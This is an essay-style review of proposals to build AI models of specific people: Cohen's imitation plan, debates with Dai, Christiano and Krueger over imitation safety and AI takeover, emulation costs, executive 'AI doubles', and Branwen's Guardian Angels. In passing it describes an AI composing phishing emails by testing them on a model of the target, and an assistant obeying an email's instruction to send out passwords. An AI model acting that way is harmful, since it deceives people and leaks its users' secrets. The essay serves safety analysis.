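A general AI might already be doing the columnist's job by the time anyone could combine her writing with a partial scan of her brain, so her newspaper might have no use for the resulting model. The assumption that such a model would be useful therefore depends on what would still require her in particular.

General AI will probably make models of individual people unnecessary for most work. The main exception is working out what a particular person would want, which a general AI needs to know to act on their behalf. People already use AI doubles of themselves at work, but almost all the evidence that the doubles help comes from the people who make or own them.

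### Imitating people instead of building general AI

In *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen suggested using models of people in place of general AI. A group of people would live in a house with a computer, which would show them images, videos and audio files. They would type responses, and an algorithm would learn to predict them. Developers would then freeze the model and run many copies of it at speeds much faster than human thought. Cohen hoped the copies could do jobs such as monitoring computers and writing code, and so stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

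Cohen's proposal didn't require imitating anyone in particular, only well-adjusted people who followed instructions. With data from many households, developers could get a particular household's response by putting its number in front of the input.

In the comments, Cohen described a version that would hand some decisions back to real people. Before each action, the model would calculate how much it expected to learn from seeing what they would do:

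expected information gain = E[KL(beliefs after seeing their action ‖ beliefs now)]

Here KL measures how far the model's probabilities would shift, and E averages over the actions possible under the model. If the gain was above a set threshold, the people would choose the action, and otherwise the model would imitate them.

### Whether general AI comes first

The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that general AI would probably arrive before Cohen's imitations, because many different systems could be as capable as a human but only a few would behave like the people being imitated. An accurate imitation also needs more specific and more expensive data. Dai expected developers to reach general AI with a crude learning algorithm and a lot of computation. The AI could then learn for itself what it needed to know about people, whereas developers would have to get an accurate imitation directly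 from the crude algorithm.

Cohen thought the two were about equally hard. A general AI has to model the world, which contains people, and an imitator has to model people, who react to the world. Suppose it takes h steps of training to predict people well. Cohen's estimates were then

training for a working imitator = h

training for a general AI that could take over the world = h + d

where d is the extra training it takes to act on those predictions. Cohen expected d to be much smaller than h. The imitator's lead would therefore be short, but a general AI could not become dangerous before the imitator was ready.

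Dai doubted that a dangerous AI would need the whole of h. A general AI can model people in as much detail as its task requires, and killing everyone may not require much detail. An imitator can't tell which details matter, so it may waste effort learning which pictures remind someone of their past. Cohen accepted that a machine can master chess without modelling people, and can drive a car with only a rough model of them. But Cohen thought that taking over the world would require a good model of how people reason, because it would mean outwitting them.

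Events since then support Dai's view of the order and part of Cohen's view of the method. Developers reached today's AI through imitation, first training base language models to predict what people write, which is closer to Cohen's proposal than to an algorithm that needs little data about people. Post-training then made the models more useful but less like people. In *Guardian Angels* (2026), Branwen writes that GPT-3 seemed to understand "Gwern" better in 2020 than GPT-5.5 Pro does in 2026, although the newer model is far more intelligent and has access to millions more tokens of Branwen's writing. This is one writer's impression, but it fits the weak correlation that Peng and colleagues found between people and their digital twins.

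Dai's argument is even stronger for a model of one named person, because the model has to match that specific person rather than a household of any sensible people, and one person supplies less data. So general AI may well arrive before a model that can predict someone's choices as accurately as that person would repeat them, although cruder models of people already exist. General AI will almost certainly arrive before emulation. djbinder expects general AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

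Dai also gave a reason to expect imitators to be less capable than a general AI. Suppose a general AI and an imitator both try to trick someone into opening a malicious email, and both can model one person perfectly. The general AI can model the target and test different emails on the model. The imitator models a human trickster, so its email can be no better than the trickster's guess about the target. Cohen agreed that the general AI would do better but thought human-level skill might be enough.

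### When the best imitation is a failure

An imitator may not even reach human level. In *Against mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered a "copycat", an AI that predicts what its user would do and then does it. He thought this more sensible than it first appears. For example, if people aren't good enough at a task, the AI could imitate a person who has help from another AI. But he found a more serious problem.

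Suppose a person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95 percent of attempts and takes about three seconds. In the other 5 percent, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds. It can knock them over almost exactly as the person does. Since the person never stacks slowly, the only thing the two can both do is fail:

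chance that robot and person do the same thing = 0.05 × (chance that the robot fails)

The person never stacks the blocks slowly, but fails to stack them 5 percent of the time. A robot that always fails therefore matches the person 5 percent of the time, which is the highest score available, and would be the hardest to tell apart from the person. The user wants a robot that stacks the blocks slowly, even though it would never match the person.

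Cohen replied that a well-trained imitator would learn every human ability it is capable of learning. He added that wanting it to find another way to complete the task amounts to wanting a safe general AI. That is true, but it supports Christiano's point. More training won't make the robot's arms any faster, so the most useful robot is one that completes the task differently from a person and is therefore a worse imitation.

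The same thing could happen with text. Suppose an accountant finds the hidden debt in 95 percent of the accounts that contain one. A model that can't find hidden debts can still write the reassuring letter that the accountant sends after missing one. This should happen less as models become more capable, but the opposite problem is already common, as with the digital twins that showed more knowledge of company fees than the people they modeled.

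Christiano's solution was to reward the AI for good results, or for how well a rater judged its actions to match the intended behaviour. AI companies now use rewards heavily, but they seldom reward an AI for resembling anyone.

### Trusting a copy

Christiano thought the copycat's main attraction was safety, because ideally it "never does anything you wouldn't do". Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument about human extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept everyone's death if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, so an advanced imitator is very unlikely to do it.

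One argument they reject comes from *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019). People plan, so a model that learns to copy their decisions will probably learn to plan as well. Krueger worried that very powerful planning may be simpler to learn than planning with human limits, so a network might plan too well for a while before it learned to plan like a person. Cohen replied in 2019 that people's recorded behaviour doesn't include taking over the world, so the data would quickly rule out a powerful planner. Krueger called this a very good argument but wasn't sure how decisive it was, since neural networks don't learn by neatly ruling out hypotheses.

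Cohen and Hutter's argument seems right for an imitator that is already accurate. It applies less well to most current person models, because companies have also trained the underlying assistants with rewards. It also isn't a reason to trust a model of a friend as one trusts the friend.

An accurate emulation would have a better claim to that kind of trust. If it is the same mind, it has the person's own motives, even in situations nobody recorded. A person model has only matched someone's behaviour on certain tests. Suppose the columnist protected a source for thirty years. Her emulation should go on protecting the source, for her own reasons. A model trained on her columns might write movingly about protecting sources but still give the name to a persistent caller. Her record of keeping the secret is not evidence of how the model would behave.

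In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder doubts that even an emulation would deserve much trust. Small errors could leave it effectively drunk or insane, and an accurate one would still face circumstances no human has faced. Developers can also see much more of what happens inside a language model, and will have put far more work into testing it. They could run the same checks on a person model, but people would then trust it because it passed those checks, as with any other AI.

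People may trust a likeness anyway. Participants in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) said they would be more comfortable with an AI clone of a manager if they already trusted the manager. Some workers said they often couldn't tell whether a message came from their manager or the AI.

### Work that needs one particular person

djbinder concludes that emulations would be no match for general AI at intellectual work. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour. At $40,000 an hour, even an emulation running at five times human speed would cost 40 times as much for the same amount of work. The chips for one emulation could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

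Better engineering would lower the price of emulation but wouldn't remove its disadvantage relative to general AI. Evolution had to build the brain from living cells, and much of what the brain does has nothing to do with abstract thought. An accurate emulation would inherit these limits, while developers of general AI can design around them. djbinder therefore thinks the case for emulation has to rest on something that requires a specific human, such as that person's identity, values or way of reflecting.

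Person models run on ordinary language models and cost about as much to use, so the cost argument doesn't apply to them. But they would still do worse work than general AI. A language model that can do the columnist's work while imitating her can also do it without imitating her. If she misunderstood pension rules, an accurate model of her should make the same mistakes, which nobody would want from a financial editor.

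So person models should also be useful only where the particular person matters, and even then it is usually better to ask the person. djbinder similarly argues that researchers studying human values can interview living people instead of using emulations. Person models are therefore most useful when the person has died, as with the columnist's daughter, or when there are more questions than the person has time to answer, as with busy executives.

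### AI doubles in 2026

According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), Jeremy Allaire, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Circle, used Claude to make an AI that thinks and writes like him, based on his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. He first used it to help with drafts. He was so impressed that he made it available to his more than 1,000 employees, who can test ideas on it before taking them to him.

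Others have made doubles for customers or students:

| Owner | What the double does | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Lenny Rachitsky, podcaster | Answers requests for advice | About 100 conversations a day |
| Alisa Cohn, executive coach | Advises people who can't afford her fee | None |
| Greg Buzek, retail analyst | Discusses some of his firm's research for $30 a month | None |
| Lou Shipley, Harvard lecturer | Holds meetings with students | Students wanted to meet him instead |

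Adam Dorrell, who runs a software company, had a similar experience to Shipley's. His double learned from about two million words, more than the columnist published, and at first he thought it was "like magic".

A hundred conversations a day is evidence that people are willing to try Rachitsky's double, but not that its advice is good. Rachitsky also advises Delphi, the company whose software he used. Even if the advice were good, that wouldn't show that imitating him had improved it. Allaire's employees might do as well with an ordinary assistant that searched his memos and quoted them, or even better, because they could see which answers came from him and which were guesses.

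Some products that people call doubles don't model anyone's thinking. The marketing chief of Wasabi, a cloud storage company, used a video of his AI avatar to present to a board meeting. This may be convenient, but it needs only his face, voice and a script.

The best controlled evidence on AI doubles of executives is less favourable than Allaire's account. *The Wade Test* (Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand, 2024) reports an experiment at a company with an AI trained on its chief executive's past communications. Employees correctly identified the AI's responses 59 percent of the time, only somewhat better than chance. But they rated a response as less helpful when they believed the AI had written it, whether or not it had. A second study, which used public statements by other chief executives, found the same effect for responses labelled as AI. A double may therefore lose some of its value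 when its owner discloses that it is an AI.

The owner's interests can also conflict with those of the people who talk to the double. *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (Stoller, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Eightfold AI, a recruitment software company, is promoting the idea of sending AI twins to first interviews. The employer needs an accurate twin, but the candidate would benefit from one slightly more impressive than they are.

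Owners are not good judges of what a double achieves for them either. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) cites trials by Anthropic in which AI agents traded on behalf of employees. The quality of the model affected the prices, but the employees didn't notice the difference. People may judge an agent less well if they helped to make it. For *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), a researcher interviewed people to build agents that could represent their preferences, for example in buying and selling solar power. According to the paper's subtitle, taking part may lead to "overtrust".

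*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and the tools improved results in supervised, in-person exams. This supports adapting AI to the people who will use it, but the trial didn't test whether an AI should imitate the instructor. Harvard Business School uses AI doubles of its professors to give students practice at pitching their companies. It could test whether the imitation helps by giving some students the same advice from an AI that doesn't imitate anyone.

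### Guardian Angels

A model of a person may be more valuable for guiding an AI that acts for that person than for answering other people's questions. As general AI makes more decisions for its users, it will need more information about what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) stresses that an AI agent can act against someone's wishes even if it has no goals of its own, because people can't fully put their preferences into words.

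Branwen proposes to solve this with *Guardian Angels*, language models that each learn the values and preferences of a single user. The user would decide what is worth doing, and the guardian would do it or supervise other AI agents doing it. The guardian would also screen messages for scams. A general assistant may follow instructions in an email to send someone a list of passwords, because some user might conceivably want that. Branwen expects a guardian to refuse because it would have learned that its user wouldn't want the passwords sent.

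A guardian would learn in two main ways:

1. It would keep training on its user's messages, corrections and decisions, so that each correction changed its weights. An ordinary assistant may lose a correction when the conversation ends. Branwen estimates that this would make the guardian more than three times as expensive to run, because each training step costs about twice as much as the prediction it follows.
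2. It would ask questions. Developers would train several versions of the model, and where their predictions disagreed, the guardian would ask the user and train on the answer. Branwen expects it to ask a lot at first, and eventually only a few hard questions a day.

This is close to Cohen's 2019 plan to call in real people when the model predicted it would learn from them, but for one user instead of a household. It also avoids part of the data problem. Branwen thinks recordings of daily life quickly stop being informative, because people rarely do anything unusual or explain their deeper preferences. A dozen good questions might reveal more than millions of words of ordinary text.

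Branwen's goal is to make people 100 times as productive. Branwen currently finishes less than one good piece of writing a month, so this would mean about

100 ÷ 31 ≈ 3

pieces a day, with around 160 minutes to read, check and approve each one. Readers might reasonably ask whether those pieces would still be Branwen's. The guardian is supposed to produce what its user would have produced, "but better", and a model that improves on someone is no longer simply predicting them.

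The plan depends on the guardian knowing when to ask. Suppose it makes 10,000 small decisions a day, would get 1 percent wrong without help, and can ask ten questions a day. Even if every question prevents a mistake, it still makes 90 mistakes that day. Branwen answers that each correction should prevent similar mistakes later. This seems plausible for repeated decisions, such as which emails to ignore, but less so for rare and important ones. A guardian could also be confident but wrong. In the HugAgent study, this happened more often to one model when it had longer interviews to work from.

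No results are available yet. In the summer of 2026, Branwen was exploring a prototype that would start with about a gigabyte of Branwen's own chat logs, essays and online comments. One planned test is to give it a one-sentence description of an essay and see whether Branwen would publish what it writes without heavy revision. Branwen has founded a company to develop the idea. Branwen believes only the user can judge whether a guardian is good, but users who like their guardian may start to agree with it, much as Turchin feared people would start to talk like their own models.

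If users recorded some of their decisions before seeing the guardian's, researchers could test whether a general AI predicts those decisions as well as the guardian does. The general AI would have asked the same questions and kept the answers as notes, but would not have been trained to imitate the user. If it did just as well, there would be little reason to pay for a guardian, which Branwen expects to cost over $1,000 a month.
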